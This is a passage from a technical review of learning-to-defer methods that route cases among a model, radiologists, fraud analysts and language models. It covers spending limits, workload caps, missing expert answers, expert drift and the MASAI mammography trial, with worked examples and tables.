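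The main two-stage evidence comes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where Montreuil and colleagues copied eight specialists to make pools of 16 and 32. With separate networks for the classifier and the experts, the decoupled loss splits into two independent parts, and mean accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between one-stage and two-stage training. The one-stage version reached about 95.5%, compared with 90.4% to 91.2% for a method from *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*. That paper's two-stage loss is the top-k surrogate at k = 1, so this is probably the closest test of the top-k surrogate on a large pool. The gap is consistent with the calculation of shrinking margins, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

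Neither paper tests k above 1, but some consequences follow from the formulas. The decoupled outputs give an estimated cost for each expert, $\alpha_j(1-u_j) + \beta_j$, and sorting these costs produces a ranking for every k. If each estimate, including the main model's, is within 0.02 of the true expected cost, the chosen set's cost is at most 0.04k above that of the best set, whatever the size of the pool. As with threshold correction, the fees enter only after training.

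PiCCE is a poor substitute for the top-k surrogate because its second place does not go to the second most accurate expert. Suppose A and an exact copy of A are right on 90% of scans, C is right on 70%, and C's mistakes are unrelated to A's. The copy is never right when A is wrong, so PiCCE's ideal ranking puts C second, while the top-k deferral loss would put the copy second. If the experts' answers go to a vote or a reviewer, C is arguably the better choice, but PiCCE has no guarantee for sets of this kind.

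### Managing a large pool

Removing duplicate experts is the easiest precaution. If two models nearly always agree in the stored training answers, the operator can keep only the one with the lower expected cost. When k is above 1, this also prevents the system from paying twice for what is usually the same answer. Two radiologists with the same strengths may still both be worth keeping if neither has time to read all the scans.

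Estimating each expert's accuracy separately also makes sense, either with the decoupled surrogate or with a small yes-or-no model for each expert. The operator can check these estimates directly. On held-out scans where a radiologist's estimated accuracy is about 0.9, roughly 90% of the radiologist's readings should be right. A softmax rejector's scores can't be checked this way because they contain only relative costs.

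When an expert specializes in a rare kind of scan, the operator should measure, on those scans, how often the system selects that expert and how accurate the system's answers are. Suppose the specialist is right on 95% of these scans, every other expert is right on 70%, and the scans make up 2% of the total. Ignoring the specialist lowers overall accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for variation between training runs. A validation set of 1,000 scans contains only about 20 of this kind, too few for a precise comparison, so the hospital may need to collect more.

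## Keeping to limits on workload and on training queries

Including fees in the training loss doesn't ensure that a hospital stays within a fixed sum per scan or within the 50 scans a radiologist has time for. A system can meet these limits by adjusting prices or by assigning a whole batch of cases together. A separate limit applies before the system is in use, when the hospital has to pay for the expert answers used to train it.

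### Turning a spending limit into a price

Let $S(x)$ be the set of entities that the system asks about input x, $e_S(x)$ the probability that their combined answer is wrong, and B the most the operator will pay per input on average. The problem is

$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}\left[e_{S(X)}(X)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \in S(X)} \beta_j\Big] \le B$$

The limit links all the inputs, because money saved on one scan can pay for a second opinion on another. Putting a price $\lambda$ on each unit of fee separates them again. For each input, the system picks the set with the lowest value of

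$$e_S(x) + \lambda \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j$$

Suppose that at some price this rule spends exactly B on average. Then no rule that spends the same or less can have a lower error, because it would also have a lower total of error and priced fees, and this rule already has the lowest total on every input.

Suppose that 30% of a hospital's scans are doubtful and the rest are clear. The system can use the main model alone, defer to A for 0.05, or take a majority vote of A, B and C for 0.12. On doubtful scans, the model is wrong 30% of the time, A 12% and the majority vote 6%. On clear scans, the error rates are 3%, 2% and 1.5%, respectively.

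| Price λ | Clear scans | Doubtful scans | Average fee | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.6 | Main model | Main model | 0 | 11.1% |
| 0.86 to 3.6 | Main model | A | 0.015 | 5.7% |
| 0.20 to 0.86 | Main model | A, B, C | 0.036 | 3.9% |
| 0.07 to 0.20 | A | A, B, C | 0.071 | 3.2% |
| Below 0.07 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0.120 | 2.9% |

If the limit is 0.03, the right price is about 0.86. At that price, A alone and the three readers are equally good value on doubtful scans. The hospital can send a random 71% of the doubtful scans to all three readers and the rest to A. This uses exactly 0.03 and gives an error of 4.4%.

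To choose $\lambda$, the operator tries several values on validation data and keeps the lowest one that holds the average fee within the limit. In a top-k system, $\lambda$ is the weight on fees in the cardinality function, so the operator must train a new k(x) for each value. It makes sense to aim slightly below the limit because the validation average is only an estimate. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1,000 validation scans, its standard error is about 0.0017, or 5% of the true average fee.

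The operator should not use the test data to choose how heavily to penalise deferral. Zhang and colleagues criticise a common way of drawing accuracy curves, which scores every test input, sorts the scores and defers from the top until the model's share of the work reaches a target. A working system can't do this, because it has to decide on each input as it arrives. On the Chaoyang tissue images, their own method also produced quite different curves depending on the target used in training, so picking the best curve afterwards makes a method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues instead build the target into training, with a penalty that equals the square of the model's shortfall from its target share and is weighted more heavily as training continues.

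### When the inputs or fees change

With a price chosen on old data, spending can exceed the limit on new data. At a price of 0.5, the hospital in the example spends 0.036 per scan. If the share of doubtful scans rises from 30% to 40%, it spends 0.048 with the same price and rejector.

An online rule corrects the price after every input. If $c_t$ is the fee just paid, the next price is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(c_t - B)\right)$$

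where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The price rises after an expensive input and falls after a cheap one. The rule doesn't need the true answers, which a hospital may learn months later or never.

Each step raises the price by at least $\eta(c_t - B)$, so the total overspend after $T$ inputs is at most $(\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1)/\eta$. In the example, the system consults nobody when the price is above 3.6, so with $\eta = 0.5$, a limit of 0.03 and a starting price of 0.86, the price never exceeds about 3.65. The average overspend over 10,000 scans is therefore at most 0.0006 per scan, whatever the mix of clear and doubtful scans. Smaller steps keep the price steadier but allow a larger overspend.

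*AFA-BANDIT* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to buy measurements of an input instead of experts' answers. In each round it chooses the set of measurements with the highest estimated value minus its priced cost, so the approach allows more than one purchase per input. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) combines a price that reacts to the latest call with a slower control based on a moving average of recent costs, so a single expensive call affects the spending plan less.

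*ParetoBandit* (2026) tested such a price in choosing among three language models. When one model became almost free partway through, $\lambda$ fell and the system used that model more. Average reward rose by 0.071 under a tight budget and by 0.018 under a loose one. In the final phase, $\lambda$ rose again and spending returned to the limit.

### Workload caps

A spending limit does nothing to stop every case going to the same person. Suppose A and B can each take one case, with these expected costs:

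| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Case 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Ranking each case separately sends both to A, who has time for only one. First-come assignment gives case 1 to A and case 2 to B, for a total of 0.50. Joint assignment swaps them, for a total of 0.17. A's time is worth much more on case 2, but the system can only determine this by comparing the two cases.

Adding a penalty of 0.10 to each case sent to A gives the same result. Case 1 then has a cost of 0.20 with A and goes to B, while case 2 has a cost of 0.15 and stays with A. Any penalty between 0.02 and 0.35 works. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proved a general version of this for systems that send each case to one agent. If each agent should receive a fixed share of the cases in the long run, the best rule subtracts an agent-specific constant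 from each agent's expected accuracy and picks the agent with the highest result. When many cases look identical to the system, the rule may also have to break ties at random.

These prices control only the long-run average. If a hospital has 200 scans a day and A's price gives A a quarter of them on average, A will receive more than 50 on almost half of all days. A strict daily cap requires assigning the day's scans together. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if case i goes to entity j and 0 otherwise, let $\hat\mu_{ij}$ be the estimated cost, and let $H_j$ be the most cases that entity j can take. The assignment problem for k entities per case is

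$$\min_z \sum_{i,j} \hat\mu_{ij} z_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = k \;\text{ for each } i, \qquad \sum_i z_{ij} \le H_j \;\text{ for each } j$$

Without the caps, the solution is the top-k set for every case. Adding the caps still leaves a standard network-flow problem, which linear programming solves exactly. If both cases in the example need two opinions and a third reader has time for both, the third reader sees them both and the choice between A and B is the same as before.

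The caps can make a fixed k impossible. If three radiologists can read 50 scans each and the main model can read all 200, 350 readings are available, but k = 2 needs 400. At most 150 scans can have two readings. Minimizing the sum of costs can't determine which ones, because the sum is always lowest with a single reading per scan. The operator can replace k with a separate $k(x_i)$ for each case and lower some of these values until the total fits. Alternatively, the solver can choose a committee for each case by the estimated error of its combined answer, counting each member's work against that member's cap. With four entities and 200 scans, there are 3,000 possible pairs of scan and committee, but the number of committees grows quickly as the pool grows. Linear programming alone may also no longer give whole-number answers.

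### Caps in fraud detection

Alves and colleagues solve the joint problem with k = 1 for batches of fraud alerts. One model takes an alert and an analyst's identity and estimates the probability that this analyst would be right. A separate classifier makes the automatic decisions, and a solver finds the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions. Only the solver uses the caps, so a manager can change them every day without retraining either model.

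They tested the system with teams of nine simulated analysts whose errors depended on each application's details. The training history contained only one analyst's decision per alert, about 2,900 decisions per analyst. During testing, each analyst and the classifier had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts. The main baseline was Verma and colleagues' one-vs-all method, which passed an alert to the next-best analyst when the best one had no capacity left. The table shows the cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. The alert rate is the share of honest applications that the first screening flags.

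| Alert rate | Weight of a false alarm | Random assignment | One-vs-all | Alves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The new method had a 6% to 15% lower cost than one-vs-all, although the first row is inconclusive because the new method had the lower cost in only 52% of the 25 test variations. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from joint assignment, because the baseline assigned alerts one at a time and also trained a separate model for each analyst. Running the solver on the baseline's estimates would have separated the two effects.

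Alves and colleagues also point out that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's record will look worse. They suggest occasionally giving each analyst randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new training data.

### Balancing work during training

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) sets upper and lower bounds on each expert's share of the work during training. The system gives every expert a probability of being selected for each input. Between training steps, it makes the smallest change to these probabilities that brings the average shares within the bounds. This multiplies each expert's probabilities by a constant factor and rescales them, so it is another way of applying a fixed penalty or bonus to each expert.

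With three pathologists on Chaoyang, the classifier handled about a quarter of the images. The unrestricted system sent 46% of the images to the pathologist who was 99% accurate. Balancing the work cut that share to 26% and lowered the system's accuracy from 97.42% to 96.35%. With only the two less accurate pathologists, balancing lowered accuracy from 90.13% to 89.69%. On the MiceBone microscope images, balancing raised accuracy, because the unrestricted system relied on whoever had been most accurate on the training images, and the experts ranked differently on the test images.

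Like a penalty chosen on validation data, these bounds limit only averages, and changing them requires retraining. They suit a policy of sharing work evenly better than a rota that changes daily.

### Queues and tired readers

Some systems must assign each case as it arrives. Wu and colleagues keep a running count for each agent, which goes up by 1 when the agent receives a case and down by the agent's target share in every round, but never below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of this count from the agent's estimated accuracy, then chooses the agent with the highest result. This is the online price rule with a separate price for each agent. A top-k system could use it by choosing the k agents with the highest results, but Wu and colleagues leave assigning several agents per case to future work. In one of their tests, assigning cases in batches of 100 gave modest but consistent improvements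 over assigning them one at a time.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which deferred questions wait in a queue for a pool of experts who are always right. The system accounts for the delay each deferral causes to later questions, so it defers less when the queue is long. It learns the language model's accuracy only from the questions it defers. If it overestimated that accuracy early on, it would stop deferring and never correct the estimate, so it uses a cautiously low estimate until it has more evidence.

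Heavy workloads can also make experts less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates one person whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls, in one example from 100% towards 70%. Its system takes the person's workload so far into account and was more accurate than earlier methods at the same share of deferred cases. The assignment problem above leaves out fatigue, since A has the same expected cost on the first scan of the day and the fiftieth. Fatigue would matter more for top-k deferral than for a system that asks one reader, because a committee of three adds to three readers' workloads with every scan.

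### Training with missing answers

With 10,000 inputs and six experts, standard training needs 60,000 answers, one from each expert on each input. Alves and colleagues need only 10,000, because their model estimates each expert's accuracy separately and never compares two experts on the same input.

Nguyen and colleagues treat each missing answer as a hidden variable. Training alternates between estimating how likely each possible missing answer is, given the input, the true label and the current models of the experts, and retraining the rejector, the classifier and the expert models on the observed answers and these estimates. In the table, the simple method keeps drawing experts until it selects one who did answer. The scores are 100 times the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs the classifier handles.

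| Data | Answers missing | Simple method | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 0% | 75.38 | 75.38 |
| | 30% | 72.80 | 73.33 |
| | 70% | 67.68 | 71.19 |
| Chaoyang, two pathologists | 0% | 89.49 | 89.49 |
| | 70% | 87.09 | 88.41 |
| MiceBone, eight annotators | 0% | 79.58 | 79.58 |
| | 70% | 81.31 | 83.10 |

On CIFAR-100, the new method lost about four points when 70% of the answers were missing, roughly half as much as the simple method lost. The MiceBone scores rose when answers were removed, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the same inconsistent annotators. That dataset therefore provides little evidence about the value of a complete set of answers. The new method also needs a separate network for each expert, which takes a lot of computation when the pool is large.

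In these experiments, the answers were missing at random. In a real hospital, chest specialists mostly read chest scans, so the records contain little evidence of how well they would read other scans. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) instead uses a few examples of each expert's work to generate artificial answers for training.

### Choosing which answers to buy

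DeSalvo and colleagues let the training algorithm choose which answers to buy. The true labels are already known, and the algorithm keeps a set of candidate rejectors that could still turn out to be the best. For each training input, it follows these steps:

1. Pick one expert at random, with equal probabilities.
2. Compute that expert's term in the surrogate loss under every remaining rejector. The largest difference between two of these values, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the query probability p.
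3. Buy the expert's answer with probability p.
4. Give a purchased answer a weight of 1 divided by its total chance of being bought.
5. Discard the rejectors whose weighted loss is clearly above the lowest.

If all the remaining rejectors give nearly the same value in step 2, the answer can't help choose between them, and the algorithm rarely requests it. With six experts and p = 0.5, the algorithm has a 1/12 chance of requesting a particular expert's answer, so it counts each answer it receives twelve times. This makes the estimated loss correct on average.

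With high probability, the best rejector stays in the candidate set, and after $T$ inputs the final rejector's excess surrogate loss is bounded by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The constants are so large that with six experts, 10,000 inputs, 2,048 candidate rejectors and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.4, although the loss can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 8 million inputs.

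A second guarantee bounds the number of queries, which grows roughly with the square root of T, or even its logarithm, if some rejector has zero surrogate loss. Otherwise, the bound includes a term proportional to T. With the logistic loss, zero loss is impossible whenever two experts are right on the same input, because their softmax shares cannot both be 1. A majority vote is useful because experts overlap in this way, so the square-root rate is not assured for a top-k system. Training still requests at most one answer per input, or 10,000 instead of 60,000 in the example.

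The experiments used ten datasets with one simulated expert per class, who was always right on that class and guessed on the rest. Accuracy was comparable to standard training. The algorithm requested 35–40% of all possible answers on datasets with two classes and less than 30% on those with more. The paper describes these figures as reductions in one sentence, but they must be the shares still requested, because requesting at most one of two answers already cuts requests by at least half.

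Most of the saving therefore comes from asking only one expert per input. On the two-class datasets, choosing when to ask reduced the share of expert answers collected from 50% to 35–40%. On the dataset with 26 experts, one answer per input is less than 4% of the total. The experiments did not include the simplest alternative, asking one random expert about every input.

A system can also keep learning after it goes into use, when it sees only the answers of the experts it asks. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, by Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, the system learns from this limited feedback while experts join and leave the pool. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* adds a learned correction to each answer the system receives, for example to remove an expert's consistent bias. While the correction is still poor, a useful expert can seem not worth asking, so the system allows for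 this error when it decides whom to ask.

### Buying answers when k is above 1

DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm trains a system that asks one expert, but its loss also works for larger k. For costs between 0 and 1, the loss gives entity j the weight $1 - \mu_j$, which depends only on that entity's own answer. The top-k deferral loss can be written with the same weights:

$$\ell_k(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} (1-\mu_j)\,\mathbf{1}[j \notin \Pi_k(x)] + M - (N-k)$$

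The last terms don't depend on the rejector, so training with the logistic loss gives the right ranking for every k, by the same argument as for the top-k surrogate. In the earlier example with costs of 0.30, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.28, the ideal shares are 0.225 for the main model, 0.273 for A, 0.270 for B and 0.232 for C, almost the same as before. Unlike with the top-k surrogate, the difference between two entities' ideal scores also stays the same as the pool grows. This extension follows from the formulas, but the paper has no experiments with k above 1. Its simulated experts would be a poor test because only one of them knows each class, so the second opinion is always a guess.

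The ranking is only part of a top-k system. Training k(x) and checking for shared mistakes both require several experts' answers on the same input, but this algorithm collects at most one. A compromise is to collect all six experts' answers on a random 1,000 of the 10,000 scans and at most one answer on each of the others. That takes at most 15,000 answers, a quarter of the 60,000 needed for every expert to answer on every scan. The 1,000 scans with all six answers can be used to train k(x) and compare committees.

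## Use with human specialists and language models

A top-k system is trained on answers its experts gave in the past. Radiologists later tire, improve, leave or start discussing cases with colleagues, and suppliers replace their language models with new versions. The experts' expected costs then change, so a ranking that was right in training can put the wrong experts first.

### Skill that changes during a shift

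Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In their method, the expert's chance of being right depends on the position t of a case in the day's sequence. The system defers when

$$P_t(m_t = y \mid x) \ge \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

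A recurrent network computes the deferral score from the current case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. It carries a summary of earlier cases forward.

In one test, simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled CIFAR-10 images. A system that ignored time was right on 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of images, and the recurrent version on 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, so most of the gain came from the daily pattern the network learnt in training. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly for a while. When Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's real answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Their chest X-ray test also showed a gain, but it used a simulated radiologist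 with deliberately exaggerated fatigue.

These systems consult one expert, but the choice of a larger set can be less sensitive to drift. In the earlier example, the expected costs are 0.15 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.28 for C, so A is no longer the best choice if its chance of error rises by more than 0.01. With k = 2, the set {A, B} remains the best until A's chance of error rises from 0.10 to 0.23.

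The system can measure an expert's accuracy only on the cases it sends to that expert. If it stops consulting a tired radiologist, it can't detect when the radiologist recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check whether an expert has recovered.

### Late answers and shared opinions

When experts have a queue, the wait becomes part of their price. The system of Saketos and colleagues defers a question when the language model's chance of being right is below

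$$\tau_t(b) = 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}$$

where b is the number of questions already waiting, $M_t(b)$ is the full cost of adding one more, and $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a consultation costs 0.05, each round of waiting costs 0.01, and the expert has a 50% chance of finishing a question in each round. For the last question of a session, the threshold is 0.94 with an empty queue and 0.76 with nine questions waiting. The system would therefore defer an answer with an 85% chance of being right in the first case and keep it in the second.

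A committee that needs every member's answer has to wait for the slowest. If each of three radiologists independently has a 90% chance of replying within a day, all three replies arrive within a day only 73% of the time.

Conferring changes experts' answers. In the earlier voting example, A, B and C err on 12%, 14% and 19% of scans, and their majority vote errs on 6% when they read independently. If B and C see A's reading first and both copy it on the same random half of the scans, the majority vote errs on 9%. Training answers collected from separate readings would not show this increase, so a hospital should collect them under the arrangement it plans to use.

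### Specialists who join later

A standard rejector has one score for each expert it was trained with and no score for a newcomer. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the rejector a description of whichever expert is available. The description comes from a *context set*, a small collection of cases with the true answers and that expert's answers. A hospital could create this set by having a new radiologist read some old scans before their first shift.

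In the simplest version, a network turns each case in the set into a vector and averages the vectors into a description $\psi_e$ of expert e. The deferral score is $g_\perp(x,\psi_e)$, a function of both the scan and the expert. Another version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, so a radiologist with a poor overall record can still receive the kind of scan they read well.

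Suppose the model is right on 80% of a group of scans, one radiologist on 95% and another on 55%, and each radiologist is on duty half the time. A system that models the average radiologist estimates 75% accuracy and never defers, whereas one that recognises who is on duty defers only to the first radiologist and is right 87.5% of the time.

Tailor and colleagues trained on ten simulated experts, then replaced five of them with new ones for testing. The context sets contained 50 images for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. Their method was more accurate than modelling the average expert, especially when the experts had different strengths. With ten classes, 50 images provide only about five per class, so the method has to rely heavily on what experts in the population have in common. Without any context set, the method sent nearly 99% of inputs to the model, which is cautious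 but would leave a new specialist with almost no cases.

Tailor and colleagues query one expert at a time, but their loss also allows a top-k version. At its minimum,

$$P(\text{expert } e \text{ is right} \mid x) = \frac{e^{g_\perp(x,\psi_e)}}{\sum_y e^{g_y(x)}}$$

The denominator is the same for every expert. A hospital could compute this probability for everyone on duty, subtract it from 1, add the fee and consult the k people with the lowest totals. This procedure follows from the formula, but the experiments do not test it.

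*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (ICLR 2026), a later paper, addresses experts who differ from those in training. It traces failures with such experts to networks that tie skills to fixed class positions. For example, if most radiologists in training were good at pneumonia, a network could learn to defer to new radiologists on pneumonia regardless of their own records. The proposed design removes this shortcut by treating the classes symmetrically.

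The conformal method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* replaces the trained rejector with a small set of assessed cases for each expert. In low-data tests, it matched or beat learned rejectors with up to 91.3% fewer expert answers. For expert pools that change during use, the online method of Montreuil and colleagues bounds the total excess loss after $T$ inputs by an amount that grows with $T^{2/3}$. Ten times as many inputs therefore reduce the bound on average excess loss to about 46% of its earlier value. The bound also grows with the number of labels and experts.

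### Breast screening with one or two readers

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a variable number of readers in routine screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, The Lancet) reports the trial's final results, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the workload.

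The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, commercial software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or above. In both groups, readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

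| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and screening found a higher share of its cancers. That share depends on both the cancers found at screening and those that appear before the next screening. The rates imply about 82 later cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these extra cancers might otherwise have appeared only after the follow-up period or never caused harm, although Hernström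 and colleagues found that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial's designers set the cut-off in advance instead of learning the rule with a deferral loss. The software estimated the risk of cancer rather than the benefit of another reading, and the rule did not choose between individual radiologists. A trained cardinality function could assign one reader to an obvious cancer, because a second opinion would add little, and two readers to a faint shadow with a lower risk score.

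The results also do not isolate the effect of varying the number of readers, because radiologists in the AI group could see the AI's scores and, after their first look, its marks. Applied Radiology's *MASAI Trial Demonstrates AI-Assisted Mammography Screening Increases Cancer Detection, Decreases Radiologist Workload* reports that the trial team intended this to create a "beneficial bias". A third group with AI support and two readers for everyone would have shown what the second reading adds.

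An earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the opinions independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the examination to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design saves no first readings because two radiologists still read every examination.

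### Dividing questions among language models

Language models are easier to study as experts because an operator can run all of them on the same questions. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024; presented at AISTATS 2026) describes a method that chooses one of three models for each question. The task was to find the exact words in a passage that answer the question, and the datasets were SQuADv1, SQuADv2 and TriviaQA.

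The main model was Llama-3.2-1B, a general-purpose model small enough for a phone. The two experts, ALBERT-Base and the much larger ALBERT-XXL, specialised in this task. The rejector had 4.39 million parameters, 0.35% of the main model's size. It scored the models separately for the first and last words of the answer, then added each model's two scores and picked the model with the highest total.

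Adding the scores can select the wrong model, because an ideal logistic score is the logarithm of a weight, and a sum of logarithms may not rank models by total cost. Suppose there are no fees, and one model always finds the start of the answer but misses the end 60% of the time. A second model misses each 25% of the time, and a third misses each 30%. The first has the highest total score, even though its expected cost is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the second. Training one rejector on the sum of the two costs would avoid this.

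On all three datasets, the system used less computation per percentage point of *exact match*, the share of answers identical to the reference, than the alternatives in the paper, including the larger Llama-3-8B and a vote among the models. It was at least four times as efficient as Llama-3-8B at similar accuracy. The vote used a lot of computation because it ran every model on every question. A vote between two selected models would have been a closer test of top-k deferral.

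A separate test on SQuADv1 compared the method with three older routers, using ALBERT-Base as the main model and ALBERT-XXL as the only expert:

| Fee for ALBERT-XXL | Measure | New method | Older routers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact match | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| 0.25 | Exact match divided by cost | 12.16 | 3.36–3.37 |
| 0.5 | Exact match divided by cost | 3.04 | 1.68 |

Sending every question to ALBERT-XXL would give almost exactly the older routers' figures, since 84.2 / (100 × 0.25) is 3.37. The fee therefore seems not to have affected their routing. By the same calculation, the new method sent about a quarter of the questions to the expert at the lower fee and about half at the higher one. A higher fee should reduce that share, so one of the new method's figures may be wrong. The ratio is also a poor measure of success, because a system that never used the expert would have an infinite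 ratio whatever its accuracy.

The cascade routing experiments of Dekoninck and colleagues are the best comparison so far between consulting several language models and choosing one in advance. Consulting several produced a large gain only when tests could check each answer. Cascade routing keeps one of the answers it collects, so these results are not direct evidence for voting.

An operator can judge a vote among models by the cost of each additional right answer. If a single-model router answers 85% of questions correctly at 1 cent per question, and a three-model vote answers 88% correctly at 3 cents per question, each additional right answer costs about 67 cents. For text answers, the operator also needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers agree.

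### Choosing what the expert sees

An expert's accuracy also depends on the available information. A radiologist may read a scan better with the patient's previous scans, for example, while another may hardly benefit. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* chooses both one expert and at most one extra source of information. If expert j receives source s, the cost is

$$c_{j,s} = \text{error}_{j,s} + \beta_j + \gamma_s$$

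where $\gamma_s$ is the price of the source. The best choice is the pair with the lowest expected cost, including the option of no extra information. The system makes this choice before it sees what the source contains.

Multiplying one smooth loss for the expert by another for the source gives an inconsistent method. Suppose expert 1 costs 0.10 without the source and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without the source. But with exponential losses, each expert's score in training is twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. Training therefore favours expert 2, because expert 1's score includes its high cost with a source it should not be given.

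The paper's alternative estimates errors relative to a *reference*, one fixed expert who answers every training case without extra information. For example, suppose the reference is wrong on 20% of cases. If another pair is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong, the pair's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Because the reference answers every training case, even cases without the paid sources improve the estimates.

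These numbers also measure shared mistakes, which the top-k deferral loss does not account for. The reference and the pair are both wrong on 12% of cases, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. A committee method could use this information, but the paper's method selects only one expert.

The experiments covered fact-checking with retrieved passages and fraud detection with additional customer data. At one price level for each task, the method's error plus fees was 0.576 for fact-checking and 0.253 for fraud detection, compared with 0.584 and 0.258 for a standard loss over all pairs. The method had the lowest average at every price tested, though by small margins.

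### What to log and recheck

For every case, an operator should record the rejector's scores, the chosen experts, each expert's answer, the combined answer, the fees and the response times. The operator can add the true answer once it is known, which in breast screening can take two years because some missed cancers appear only between screenings.

The operator should measure each expert's accuracy on randomly chosen cases, as Alves and colleagues suggest. A hospital with 10,000 scans a month could have all three radiologists read a random 200. For a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, the standard error of each month's estimate is about 2 percentage points, so a fall to 85% would usually become clear within a few months once the true answers are known. At the fees used earlier, these readings cost 24 a month, compared with 900 for sending every scan to A and B. Mou and colleagues warn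 that managers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions.

The operator can measure agreement among experts immediately and use it to check their estimated error rates. When two experts disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. If A and B have estimated error rates of 10% and 12% but disagree on 30% of a random sample, at least one estimate is too low. Unusually high agreement can mean that the experts have begun to confer or make the same mistakes, so the operator should record each answer before any discussion.

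The average fee and the share of inputs sent to each expert show whether the system still behaves as it did in validation. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Mao, 2026) identifies imbalance between experts as a cause of poor results in two-stage deferral, so a specialist who receives almost no cases is worth checking separately. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues) shows that attackers can also manipulate deferral decisions by altering inputs.

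Changes in the inputs can also shift these shares. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography system at 12 sites, the team had to recalibrate the decision threshold because the data differed too much from the earlier data. With a rule like the Swedish one, if a new scanner raised the share of examinations with the top score from 10% to 20%, the planned readings per woman would rise from 1.1 to 1.2, even if the women's actual risk had not changed. The operator should recheck the thresholds, the ranking and k(x) on recent cases after any change of scanner, model version or staff.
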